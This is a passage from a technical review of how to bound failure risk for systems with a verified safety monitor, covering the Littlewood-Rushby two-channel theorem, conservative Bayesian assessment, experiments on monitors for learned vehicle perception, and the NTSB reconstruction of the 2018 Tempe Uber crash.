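Littlewood and Rushby's solution grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Either of its two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

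They call a channel perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. A valid proof is good evidence of this but does not guarantee it, because the specification may be wrong. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, which is an occasion when the system has to act. Let pB be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail. Then

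P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB.

The proof takes three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so a system failure requires that A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail together with A, so the proof assumes the worst, that B fails whenever A does. The probability of a system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
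3. B either contains a fault or does not, and this stays the same from one demand to the next. If pA and pB are known, learning that B is imperfect says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The probability of both is therefore pA × pB.

The last step would not work with B's failure rate. If one detector misses an obstacle, fog is more likely to be present, so the other detector is more likely to miss it too. But fog does not make it more likely that B's developers left a fault in its code.

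The drawback is that pB does not reflect how rarely a fault causes trouble. If we know that B misses some obstacles in fog, B is certainly imperfect, so pB is 1 and the bound is no better than pA alone.

### Uncertainty about the probabilities

The theorem holds for known values of pA and pB, but assessors never know these values. Littlewood and Rushby therefore separate uncertainty in the world from uncertainty about the world. For example, a person who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. If they don't know whether it is fair, they have a further uncertainty, which they can reduce by tossing it many times. The theorem deals with uncertainty in the world, but assessors' beliefs about pA and pB can still depend on each other.

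For example, suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood the task. If they did, pA is 10⁻⁴ and pB is 10⁻³. If they misunderstood it, pA is 10⁻² and pB is 10⁻¹. The averages are about 1.1 × 10⁻³ for pA and 1.1 × 10⁻² for pB, and their product is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the average of pA × pB is 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁴, which is about eight times higher.

Littlewood and Rushby propose to represent all such doubts by a separate probability C that something defeats both channels, and to assume that the system then always fails. The bound becomes approximately C + PA × PB, where C, PA and PB are the assessors' average estimates. They consider values of 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for PA and 10⁻² for PB plausible, which gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵. They see little prospect of justifying a C much below 10⁻⁵, so better channels would at most halve this bound.

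They also report Littlewood and Povyakalo's way to avoid estimating C, which they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The method doesn't limit how high the failure probability could be within the remaining 15% of doubt.

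### The bound for a monitored system

At Sizewell, each protection system acts only when the reactor needs it. A shuttle's detector and planner work continuously, and for systems of this kind Littlewood and Rushby replace pA with a failure rate per hour. A dangerous failure now means that the main system violates the safety condition and the monitor doesn't detect it. A monitor that overlooks a violation is imperfect by definition, so the same reasoning gives the product of the main system's failure rate and the monitor's probability of imperfection. After adding a term for whatever the two have in common, they get

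dangerous failure rate ≤ M1 + FA × PB1.

M1 is the rate of failures caused by mechanisms that the main system and the monitor share, such as a common sensor. FA is the rate of all other dangerous failures of the main system, and PB1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting them.

The following figures for the shuttle are illustrative. The detector misses obstacles at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, which a test record of 3,000 encounters without a miss would allow. The planner makes dangerous errors at the same rate, for instance by driving too fast towards an obstacle the detector reported. PB1 is 10⁻³.

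If the monitor reads the detector's output, a missed obstacle defeats both, so the misses belong to M1. Only the planning errors remain in FA:

10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

If the monitor has its own lidar check, M1 contains only the obstacles that both the detector and the lidar check miss. Suppose the check is blind to 1 in 100 of the obstacles that the detector misses. M1 is then 10⁻⁶, and FA consists of the other misses and the planning errors, 1.99 × 10⁻⁴ in total:

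10⁻⁶ + 1.99 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

For the fleet of 100 shuttles, this is the difference between one dangerous failure every 10 days and one every 2.3 years. The table repeats the calculation for other values of PB1.

| Probability that the monitor is imperfect (PB1) | Monitor reads the detector's output | Monitor has its own lidar check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no credit for the monitor) | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
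| 10⁻¹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0 (certainly perfect) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

With a monitor that reads the detector's output, even a perfect proof only halves the risk. A team that left out M1 and multiplied the full 2 × 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻³ would claim 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 500 times too low. With the lidar check, verification greatly reduces the risk until PB1 reaches about 10⁻³. After that, the check's blind spots account for most of the risk.

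Littlewood and Rushby expected M1 to be much smaller than FA, and thought suitable design could keep it small. That is reasonable for an aircraft fuel system, where the shared parts are simple level sensors. In an automated vehicle whose monitor relies on the detector, the shared part is the detector itself, which may be the least reliable component.

PB1 should refer to the monitor's handling of what its sensor can perceive, and M1 should include the rest, including the lidar check's blind spots. Counting the blind spots in PB1 would put the shuttle in the first row of the table, because a monitor with a known blind spot is certainly imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make a related distinction. They treat how well a monitored property matches the real danger as a matter of reliability, not of perfection, because it varies from case to case.

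The figure of 1 in 100 then matters most, and it is hard to establish. It applies only to obstacles that the detector misses. A lidar check that misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 overall might miss 1 in 10 of these, because low or dark objects are hard for both to detect. M1 would then be 10⁻⁵, and the bound would be about the same. By the rule of three, a claim of 1 in 100 needs about 300 independent detector misses, all caught by the monitor. At 10⁻⁴ misses per hour, collecting that many would take 3 million hours of driving, so the team has to stage or simulate most of them.

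The bound also counts every alarm as a success. Littlewood and Rushby leave recovery after an alarm to a larger system and to later work. If the shuttle's brakes failed to prevent the collision after 1 in 1,000 justified alarms, this would add at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour to the risk, the same amount as the monitor's possible imperfection adds.

### False alarms and their cost

Littlewood and Rushby bound the rate of false alarms in the same way:

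false alarm rate ≤ M2 + FB2 × PB2.

M2 covers false alarms that come from shared mechanisms. PB2 is the probability that the monitor has any fault that could cause a false alarm, and FB2 is the rate of false alarms if it has one. If c1 is the cost of a dangerous failure and c2 the cost of a false alarm, the risk per hour is at most

c1 × (M1 + FA × PB1) + c2 × (M2 + FB2 × PB2).

They conclude that if M2 is small, either a false alarm must do little harm or PB2 must be very low, for example 10⁻⁶. Testing can relax the requirement on PB2. If tests without a false alarm support an FB2 of about 10⁻³, a PB2 of 10⁻³ is enough.

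For a monitor that reads lidar data, M2 is unlikely to be small. Suppose snow and spray cause one false stop per 100 hours, and M2 includes these stops too. Suppose also that a dangerous failure causes 1,000,000 units of harm and a needless stop on a campus road causes 10. Without a monitor, the shuttle's risk is 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 1,000,000, or 200 units per hour. With the monitor and its lidar check, the risk is 1.2 units per hour from dangerous failures plus 0.1 from false stops. On a motorway, where other vehicles could run into a stopped car, a false stop might cause 100,000 units of harm. False stops alone would then add 1,000 units per hour, and the vehicle would be safer without the monitor. With these figures, the monitor reduces the total risk as long as a false stop causes less than about 20,000 units of harm. A false alarm did far too much harm on American Airlines Flight 903, where it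 blanked the pilots' displays during a stall.

### How anyone could justify a value for PB1

Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple channel with thorough formal verification, but they admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. Assessors have to judge how much of the channel the proof covers, whether the specification captures the real safety requirement, and how far to trust the tools. If a test reveals even one failure, it disproves the claim of perfection, and the developers must replace the channel.

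In principle, PB1 is a frequency. Zhao and colleagues imagine an urn containing every program that equally competent developers could have produced for the task with the same methods, and PB1 is the probability of drawing an imperfect one. By the rule of three, estimating PB1 at 10⁻³ from experience would require a record of about 3,000 comparable monitors, with no fault ever found in any of them. No team has such a record for verified perception monitors, so a PB1 of 10⁻³ is a judgement.

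Passing every test is limited evidence that a monitor is perfect, because it may have a fault so rare that the tests never trigger it. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues found that in the worst case even an unlimited number of successful tests does not raise confidence in perfection.

They solve this by calling a channel quasi-perfect if its failure probability per demand is at most ε, a number small enough that a failure is unlikely in the whole life of the system. A reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years has a 99% chance of never failing if ε is 10⁻⁴. Road vehicles need a much smaller ε. The fleet of 100 shuttles meets 100 obstacles a day, or 365,000 in ten years, so the same standard requires an ε of about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

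If pB now stands for the probability that channel B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

The second term is the same as before. The first term covers the case where B is quasi-perfect, meaning that it fails with a probability of at most ε. The bound doesn't multiply ε by pA, because B's rare failures might occur on exactly the demands where A also fails.

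With this definition, long testing is useful because a channel worse than ε would eventually fail. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures. The assessor starts with a probability of at least 90% that the channel is perfect, and ε is 10⁻⁶.

| Tests without a failure | Bound on the probability that the channel is not perfect | Bound on the probability that it is not quasi-perfect |
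|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 10,000,000 | 2.8% | 0.00013% |

The improvement comes only when the number of tests is well above 1/ε. For the shuttle fleet's ε of 3 × 10⁻⁸, a team would need hundreds of millions of representative encounters, which it could get only in simulation.

A reviewer asked Zhao and colleagues whether assessors who face legal consequences would be more willing to state a few such probabilities than a full distribution. The researchers replied that a few figures are much easier to give, and that an assessor who cannot justify even these should decline to make the claim. The calculation is therefore only as reliable as a judgement that few people have practice in making.

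### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a distribution describing the assessor's beliefs before the tests, and updates it with the results. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that if there are few or no failures, the choice of prior largely determines the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs that the assessor can defend, and uses the prior that gives the worst result among all those that fit these beliefs.

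Suppose an assessor believes with 90% probability that the monitor is perfect and won't say anything about how bad it might be otherwise. The monitor then handles n encounters without a failure. If an imperfect monitor has a probability u of getting through n encounters, the probability that this one gets through the next n is

(0.9 + 0.1u²) / (0.9 + 0.1u).

The worst case is a monitor of intermediate reliability, at u ≈ 0.49, where the formula gives 97.4%. A very unreliable monitor would already have failed, and a very reliable one will probably get through the next n as well. The assessor can therefore claim at least 97.4%, however reliable the imperfect monitor is.

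*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves the general problem, including cases with observed failures. It also shows how much more testing a conservative assessment requires when there is little prior confidence. To claim a 99% probability that a program will handle its next 46 demands, an assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure. One conservative version of the same prior needs 46,861. A single failure raises these totals to 9,229 and 52,320, and reduces the probability of perfection to zero. The calculation assumes independent demands, and Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can change the results significantly.

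Observed failures also expose a weakness in the original theorem. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, examined the assumption that an imperfect channel B fails whenever A does. This assumption is cautious before any testing and remains so if neither channel fails. But if the detector misses a person and the monitor stops the shuttle, the calculation makes it certain that the monitor is perfect, because the assumption implies that an imperfect monitor would have failed too. One successful stop cannot prove that. A team can use the assumption to calculate a bound in advance, but should not use it to update PB1 from a log of the monitor's successes.

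Several studies apply conservative Bayesian inference to automated vehicles without giving the learned software a probability of perfection. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that software built on machine learning cannot be expected to be free of faults. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to vehicles that have already failed in operation. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the method could reduce road testing to a feasible amount, but only if confidence in the vehicle is already fairly high.

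*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a vehicle that moves from winter to summer operation in the same city. In its invented example, the assessor starts out 80% confident for each season that the vehicle fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and 90% confident that it is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this to 89.9%. The winter record is equivalent to about 120 summer scenarios, and a longer one would add little confidence.

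The 90% is again a judgement. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support it with a lower share of adverse scenarios in summer (9%) than in winter (14%), but these shares don't determine the figure. They also assess the vehicle as a whole, without separating the detector from a monitor. They leave changes to the software for future work, so a team cannot yet use their method to work out how much of its old evidence it can keep after retraining the detector.

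## Simulation and laboratory experiments on monitored detectors

The risk calculation assumed that the shuttle's lidar monitor misses 1 in 100 of the obstacles that the detector misses. Experiments can test this figure by measuring the monitor's coverage, the share of dangerous situations that it detects and resolves. The shuttle needs coverage of about 99%. In the most informative experiment, coverage was between 54% and 76% and changed as the learned component received more training.

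### A learned driver with a lidar monitor

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) used a simulated car whose neural network turns sensor data directly into driving commands, without a separate detector. They saved the network at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and paired each version with the same monitor. The monitor contains no machine learning and uses a lidar that the network doesn't. It finds objects, estimates their speed from two successive scans, and brakes the car if one is too close.

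Each version drove 600 trips through a simulated town at each of four traffic levels. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

To test whether the monitor prevents a given crash, Terrosi and colleagues first ran each trip without it until the car crashed or arrived, and recorded every command. Then they replayed the same commands with the monitor running. Until 2 s before the crash, they only logged its alarms and counted them as false. Otherwise, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. In the last 2 s, an alarm made the car brake, and the monitor succeeded if the car avoided the collision. At its top speed of 50 km/h, the car travels about 28 m in 2 s.

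| Traffic | Measure | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Crashes per km, driver alone | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| | Coverage | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| | Crashes per km with monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |
| Double pedestrians | Crashes per km, driver alone | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| | Coverage | 73% | 73% | 70% | 66% | 54% |
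| | Crashes per km with monitor | 0.257 | 0.130 | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.147 |
| Double vehicles | Crashes per km, driver alone | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| | Coverage | 71% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
| | Crashes per km with monitor | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.204 |
| Double both | Crashes per km, driver alone | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| | Coverage | 73% | 74% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
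| | Crashes per km with monitor | 0.262 | 0.192 | 0.237 | 0.240 | 0.220 |

The monitor made every version safer. C5 was the safest version at all four levels without the monitor, but C2 was the safest with it. The largest reversal came with double vehicles, where C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 when neither had the monitor and 18% more often when both did.

Terrosi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Each coverage figure comes from at most 600 crashes, which is probably enough to rule out chance as the reason for a drop from 76% to 57%. The differences in the crash rate with the monitor are smaller and less certain, especially the 4% in default traffic, although they are in the same direction at every level.

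A monitor handles some kinds of hazard better than others, and training changes the mix of hazards that the detector misses. Suppose a shuttle's detector misses 100 obstacles in some period. Ninety are large enough for the lidar monitor to find and ten are too low, so the monitor's coverage of the misses is 90% and the shuttle hits ten obstacles. After retraining, the detector misses only 40, of which 25 are large and 15 are low. Its miss rate has fallen by more than half, but the monitor's coverage has dropped to 62.5% and the shuttle hits 15 obstacles instead of ten.

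### Why a coverage figure expires

Many safety arguments calculate the accident rate as

accident rate = rate of dangerous situations × (1 − coverage).

The formula is correct if both figures come from the same version of the learned component, and the table's crash rates with the monitor follow from it. It is a mistake to measure coverage for one version and reuse it for another. Averaged over the four traffic levels, C5 with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per km. With C2's coverage, the formula gives 0.107, which is 39% too low.

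After retraining the detector, a team can keep its proof of the monitor's code but must measure the coverage again. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that every change to the learned component requires a new quantitative assessment of the whole system. This requires a lot of testing, though measuring two moderate rates separately takes far less than measuring their small product. To support the shuttle's figure of 1 in 100 again, the team would need about 300 new detector misses, which take longer to collect when the detector is better.

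The simulation was primitive, with even the best driver crashing every 3.4 km in default traffic, and the results come from a single course of training. Because the driver had no separate detector, crashes caused by missed obstacles can't be separated from those caused by bad steering. The replay also ignored the monitor's early alarms, so the monitor could not cause accidents, whereas on a real road a needless stop can lead to a rear-end collision. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that such reversals can occur, not as evidence of how common they are.

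False alarms made up between 0.4% and 1% of the safe simulation steps. At ten steps per second, that is 144 to 360 alarm steps per hour, probably in clusters. Some may have been useful early warnings that came more than 2 s before a crash.

### Checks on whether the detector can be trusted

A different kind of monitor estimates whether the detector is currently reliable. It may look for input unlike the training data, estimate the uncertainty of the detector's result, or check for consistency over time. Ferreira and colleagues list the situations such a monitor has to handle. The object may belong to a class the network never learned, such as a dog on the road. A familiar object may appear in fog or in an unusual form, such as an overturned truck. Someone may have deliberately altered the scene. The network can also be wrong about ordinary input.

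These monitors are usually learned or statistical themselves. Nobody can specify which images are familiar or which ones the detector will get right, so engineers fit the monitor to examples and choose a threshold. They could prove that the code compares a score with the threshold, but not that the detector is correct whenever the score passes.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor whose rules are written in temporal logic, which states precisely what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. The basic statements in these rules concern distances between images, as calculated by a pretrained neural network. In one example, a robot arm must not grasp an object. Reference images show the object not grasped, and the rule holds as long as the current image lies within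 a distance of 0.409 of one of them. In four successive images the distance is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the monitor reports a violation at the fourth. The logic is exact, but whether 0.409 separates "grasped" from "not grasped" depends on the network and on the data used to set the threshold.

A learned check with a known error rate is certainly imperfect, so the bound by Littlewood and Rushby shows no benefit from adding it. The team has to test the check and the detector together to measure how much the check helps.

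### Unfamiliar input is not the same as an error

Researchers often test these monitors by checking whether they recognise input that differs from the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is the wrong test, because a monitor's purpose is to catch the network's errors. A network can make errors on familiar input and handle unfamiliar input correctly. In one example, brightening the images reduces a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejects all the brightened images as unfamiliar discards four correct results for every error it catches.

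The researchers tested the argument on 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two types of network. The images showed new classes of object, had changed brightness, blur or resolution, or contained deliberate attacks. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a monitor that recognises them perfectly. For new classes, this monitor still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. For altered images and attacks, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct results.

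They then compared six real monitors. The ranking changed when they counted errors caught instead of unfamiliar images recognised, so a team that relies on the usual test may choose the wrong monitor. These monitors miss some errors because engineers fit them to the network's training data, which includes images the network gets wrong. Removing those images raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with hardly any loss of precision. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitor thresholds, also judges monitors by the errors they catch.

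The experiments covered only image classification, and the shares depend on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Normal service will contain few. Suppose 1 in 200 of the shuttle's encounters is unfamiliar, and the detector misses 1 in 10 of those and 1 in 1,000 of the others. In 200,000 encounters it misses 100 unfamiliar obstacles and 199 familiar ones. A perfect check for unfamiliar input would catch a third of the misses and raise 900 false alarms on unfamiliar obstacles that the detector had found.

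### NASA's centreline tracking

Some monitors check the conditions around the detector, such as light and weather. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) presents one developed at NASA for an unmanned aircraft that follows the runway centre line. A neural network estimates the aircraft's offset and heading from a wing camera. The researchers ran it in a flight simulator. Each run takes about three minutes, so they used a statistical model to choose new test cases close to the boundary between safe and unsafe runs.

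The tests exposed two weaknesses. The designers had trained the network only on images taken at 9 am, and tracking effectively stopped working after 2 pm, when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. The researchers also placed a black patch in the camera image to imitate dirt on the lens. One network performed very well unless the patch covered certain areas. A second performed worse overall but was less sensitive to the dirt.

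He and Schumann turned these findings into some of the 28 requirements that the monitor checks while the aircraft taxis. If dirt appears in a critical area, the monitor switches to the second network. If neither network is suitable, it switches to a verified fallback. Under another requirement, the monitor raises an alarm if the network's output stays constant for too long. This check would catch a network that always reports "centre, heading straight", which the dead-reckoning monitor for TaxiNet accepts.

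A rule about the time of day is easy to verify, but the time of day is only a proxy for the real problem, the shadow. The published rule allows operation until 2:30 pm, half an hour after performance starts to fall. Several other requirements depend on the network's own estimate of the aircraft's position, so a plausible but wrong estimate can pass them. In the 2023 version of the study, He and Schumann give a switching rule that avoids switching back and forth by waiting until the image has been blurred for 10 s, during which the shuttle would travel 100 m.

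The work shows how to derive a monitor's rules from simulation, but neither version reports how many failures the monitor caught or how many false alarms it raised.

### Learned rules about operating conditions

Engineers can also learn the rules from data. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines measured conditions with the uncertainty of the data and the network to estimate how far an automated parking system can rely on its detector. It uses a Bayesian network, which links causes and effects by probabilities, and learns limits for safe operation from simulated drives.

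The published examples show why a person has to review such rules. One forbids speeds above 43.79 km/h in certain light and visibility. Another permits speeds above 56.64 km/h in the same conditions if it isn't raining too hard. In heavier rain, the rules permit these speeds when visibility is below about 2.6 km and forbid them when visibility is better.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tested a monitor with human-readable rules. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a situation can partly belong to a category. From recorded driving images, the monitor learned ten groups of conditions described by weather, road type, time of day and image quality. It marked two groups as conditions in which the detector is unreliable, such as in certain dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. A safety engineer can inspect these groups and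 exclude them from the approved operating conditions.

The weather, road type and time of day came from labels supplied with the images. A vehicle would need another way to determine them, possibly a second neural network.

Salvi and colleagues compared the monitor with three other learned monitors and one that raised alarms at random. They measured the safety gain (the share of images in which the monitor caught an error), the remaining hazard (the share in which it didn't) and the availability cost (the share with a needless alarm). The most relevant test concerns missed cars directly ahead. The published shares for this test correspond to very few images, and converting them back into counts gives the following:

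| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Images with a needless alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 of 10 | 43.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 5 of 13 | 39.1% |
| Decision tree | 3 of 13 | 39.6% |
| Neural network | 11 of 13 | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy logic | 0 of 13 | 3.2% |

The fuzzy monitor caused by far the fewest needless alarms but caught none of the hazardous misses. The neural network caught most of them by raising an alarm on more than three quarters of all images. A monitor that raises alarms at random on 77% of images would catch about 77% of the misses, so none of the five monitors clearly beats chance. The totals should be equal but are 10 and 13, which suggests that Salvi and colleagues did not evaluate all the monitors on exactly the same images.

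These figures don't support the abstract's claim of a larger increase in safety than other monitors achieve. Salvi and colleagues attribute the low safety gain to the detector already operating only in conditions where it is reliable, which leaves little to improve. But when they counted every missed object, harmless or not, the detector missed something in about 41% of the images, and the fuzzy monitor caught only 4% of those cases.

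The groups of conditions were more useful for the safety case, although the resulting bound is weak. Salvi and colleagues calculate at most 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ hazardous misses of a stopped car per frame, or about 18 per hour at ten frames per second. The bound is deliberately pessimistic because it counts every missed frame as a crash, whereas in their own analysis a crash requires 14 misses in a row.

### Consistency over time

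A recent benchmark measures how well a monitor can recognise missed objects from the detector's internal signals. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, used nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and a widely used lidar detector. Their monitor condenses the detector's neuron activity into a few statistics per frame. A small neural network then uses four successive frames, spanning 1.5 s, to estimate whether the detector has just missed an object. They trained it on frames for which they knew whether the detector had missed one. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) similarly trains a monitor to predict missed people, but adds knowledge from a large pretrained model.

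The test contained 6,019 frames from 150 scenes, about 50 minutes of driving. In 918 frames the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car. The team can set the alarm threshold to catch more misses at the price of more false alarms:

| Frames with a miss that the monitor catches | False alarms among frames without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
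| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

At the 95% setting, the monitor catches about 872 of the 918 frames and raises about 3,900 false alarms. Even at the 50% setting, it raises a false alarm every 2.5 s on average. A shuttle that stopped for every false alarm would hardly move. It could slow down instead, but at the 80% setting it would slow down on half of all ordinary frames.

Using several frames helped only slightly. Given one frame with a miss and one without, the monitor scored the frame with the miss higher 70.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for a version that used single frames. The detector's own confidence was right only 43.6% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect this is because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and therefore more chances for one high score. A missed object may have no score at all,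 in which case an uncertainty estimate based on the detector's output has no data on that object.

Yatbaz and colleagues describe their monitor as a lightweight additional signal, not a safety mechanism on its own. Their figures may be slightly optimistic because they chose the thresholds in the table using the test frames. A team deploying the monitor would have to set the threshold in advance and might catch fewer misses than planned.

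### Why the results are hard to compare

The experiments differ in where the errors came from and in what counted as a success.

| Study | Source of the errors | What counted as a catch | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrosi and colleagues | The learned driver's own mistakes in simulation | The car avoided the crash | 54–76% | 0.4–1% of safe steps |
| Guérin and colleagues | Image classifiers given familiar and unfamiliar images | Rejecting a wrong result | Usually under 93%, even for a perfect detector of new classes | None for new classes, many for altered images |
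| He and Schumann | Changed light and simulated dirt | Not measured | Not reported | Not reported |
| Salvi and colleagues | The detector's own misses in recorded images | An alarm on an image with a hazardous miss | 0 of 13 | 3.2% of images |
| Yatbaz and colleagues | The detector's own misses in lidar recordings | An alarm on a frame with a miss | 95%, by choice of threshold | 75.9% of frames without a miss |

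Only Terrosi and colleagues checked whether the intervention prevented the crash. An alarm on a single frame may come too late, or concern an object that the detector finds again a tenth of a second later. The studies also define false alarms differently. If the detector misses a car parked beside the lane, an alarm counts as false in the fuzzy monitor's test for hazardous misses but may count as correct in the lidar benchmark.

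Injected errors can make a monitor look better than it is. The Perception Simplex tests deleted a stationary vehicle from the detector's list, and the certified control tests made the software filter out plastic cables. A lidar monitor can easily find a whole vehicle in clear view, but the obstacles a real detector misses are more likely to be small, dark or partly hidden, which makes them harder for the monitor to find too. To measure coverage for the shuttle, a team would have to collect cases where its current detector missed an obstacle, replay each encounter with the monitor controlling the brakes, and count needless stops per hour of ordinary driving.

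## Evidence from accidents and from systems in service

In laboratory tests, researchers choose which errors a monitor has to handle. Accident investigations document errors that nobody planned, sometimes second by second, and records from vehicles in service show how often the vehicles brake unnecessarily and what harm results.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by street lights, but had no crosswalk where she crossed. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 72 km/h with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed it from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated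 Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The radar detected the woman 5.6 s before the impact, and the lidar detected her 0.4 s later. The failure began in the software that predicted her path. It based each prediction on the object's recent track and on a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and assumed they would stay where they were. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its track and started a new one. It also never assigned pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road.

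The table's last column gives an assessment of what a monitor could have done at each step, whether it read the positions from the detector's output or measured them with its own lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Could a monitor have braked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path | No, one detection shows no movement |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | No, she was outside the lane |
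| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or other, changing several times | Standing still or moving along the next lane | Only by tracking her sideways movement |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane | Only by tracking her sideways movement |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Yes |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Yes, but probably too late to stop |
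| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Too late |

At 1.5 s before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 s, steering around her was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second. The software then suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

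After the delay, the software would brake up to its limits only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, and it began doing this 0.2 s before the impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds. She started to steer 0.02 s before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h, and braked only after the impact. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

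### What a monitor could have changed in Tempe

A monitor that relied on the software's predicted paths would not have acted until 1.2 s before the impact, when the software first predicted a collision. A monitor that used only the reported positions could have acted at 1.5 s, when the woman was partly in the lane. The car was then about 28 m from her, based on its recorded speeds. Police determined that the car could slow at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². If the brakes had responded within 0.3 s, it would have stopped about 1 m short of her. With the shuttle's reaction time of 0.5 s, it would have hit her at about 26 km/h instead of 63 km/h, unless she had already walked clear.

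These figures assume that the monitor could brake at full force. Under Uber's limits, the car would have taken 1.4 s to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², and if it had started braking 1.5 s before the original impact, it would still have hit her at about 47 km/h. The safety case's claim that the fallback works was therefore false for this situation, whatever the monitor detected.

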